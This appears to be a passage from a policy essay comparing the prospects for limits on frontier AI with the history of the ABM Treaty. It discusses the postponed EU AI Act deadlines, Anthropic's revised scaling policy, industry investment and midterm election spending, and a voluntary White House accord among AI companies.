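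Finke would also end the agreement after five years unless governments agreed on the conditions for relaxing it or extended it for two more years. He recognizes that companies might use the time to prepare for a restart and that lobbyists would know from the end date when to apply pressure. The ABM Treaty's opponents needed almost thirty years to find a president willing to end it, whereas opponents of a fixed-term agreement would only need to prevent its renewal.

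### Limits already loosened

Governments and companies have already postponed or removed some limits on AI. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. The first of those duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them to December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

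In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European firms, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, published a letter calling for a two-year pause. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules were making Europe less competitive. The European Commission refused at first. When it proposed a delay that November, it said the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready.

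This is better evidence of business influence than anything in the ABM record, because the companies publicly asked for something specific and got much of it. The evidence is still incomplete, since the missing standards were a real problem and might have forced a delay anyway. The letter also asked for a pause in the rules for general-purpose models, the part of the law closest to frontier AI, but those rules took effect on schedule in August 2025.

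Anthropic's change was simpler because the company had made the rule itself. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but a new version dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

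So the pressure came from competition, and Anthropic could respond to it without anyone's permission. That suggests a company's promise is a weak limit even when the company believes in the promise's purpose. It doesn't show that Anthropic would undermine a binding rule, since a rule that also stopped its competitors would remove the competitive pressure.

### Investment and election money

AI companies have far more at stake than missile defense contractors did. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). That is about ninety times the $7.7 billion the federal government spent on missile defense in the year the ABM Treaty ended. The comparison is rough because the figures aren't adjusted for inflation and not all the new data centers are for AI.

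Missile defense contractors depended on one government program, while AI firms earn most of their revenue from customers, although a few, such as Palantir and Anduril, also want work on Golden Dome. Congress could stop an Army prototype or an SDI test by refusing to fund it. To stop a training run funded by customers and investors, it would have to pass a law and enforce it. An AI limit would also affect the many businesses that use these products, a much broader constituency than Huntsville's. However, a company that builds space weapons has nothing to sell if a treaty bans them, while an AI company under a training limit could keep selling its existing models.

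Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, openly seeks a single set of light-touch national AI rules. The dispute over AI regulation is partly about whether national rules should override state laws, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. The network spent at least $54 million on the 2026 midterm elections, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First, which favors stricter rules and has received money from Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei, spent more than $63 million.

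The AI money totals about eight times what weapons companies gave in the 2000 election, without adjusting for inflation. But weapons companies had many interests besides missile defense, and no weapons company is known to have paid for a campaign to keep the ABM Treaty. More than half of the AI money came from the group that wanted tighter rules.

The results were not a clear victory for either group. Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races, with two still undecided when NDTV Profit reported, and Public First's won 10 of 17. But many of Leading the Future's candidates ran in safe seats and would probably have won without its help. Only 5% of the direct spending by AI committees went to contested general-election races, according to Sledge's analysis in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

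In the most expensive contest, a Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law, and Public First spent $15 million to support him. Bores lost, which might discourage other legislators from writing such laws. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* quotes Sacha Haworth, a critic of the industry, who told Wired that intimidation was the purpose. But two other legislators who wrote state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won seats in Congress with Public First's help. The candidate Leading the Future backed most heavily in the general election, a Republican running for Senate in South Carolina, lost a seat her party normally holds.

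Donations to candidates in safe seats may matter more later. In the missile defense studies, contributions were a better predictor of which House members would put their names on bills than of how members would vote on the floor. The winning candidates backed by Leading the Future will help write any national AI law, and the group plans to spend again in 2028. Public opinion may limit what the group can get, since two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good.

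### Companies that ask for limits

Some of the people with the most to gain from AI have asked for slower development. Finke reports that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said they favored a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for coordination within the industry and between governments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with him, according to ANI (2026). OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety rules that month (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*).

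Current and former employees of AI companies took their warnings to the New York City Council in October, according to *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (KSAT, 2026). In November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that researchers would have to leave the "default path" for people to stay in control.

The missile defense record has little to match this. Bell Laboratories criticized Safeguard, but unlike the AI executives, it was trying to leave the business. Statements like these are easy to make, and a leading company might also welcome rules that are harder for smaller rivals to meet. Amodei's political spending is more convincing because it helped elect legislators who have already regulated AI companies. OpenAI's position is less clear because its president, Brockman, helped fund the campaign for lighter rules. The New York Times reported that in September he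 backed out of a further $25 million donation.

So far these requests have produced a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The one-page document asks each company for internal controls, an internal safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee to follow up on problems (IANS, *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*). Trump called it morally binding, but the government cannot enforce it. At the launch, the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

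The accord doesn't limit how powerful an AI system can be, so companies have little reason to weaken it. Its weakness is closer to that of Anthropic's old pledge, because the companies set the standards they will be judged by. But at a White House meeting on 3 December, they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* reported that they will coordinate the work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Also by 31 January, each company "will aim to" have a committee of its own board check whether it has complied.
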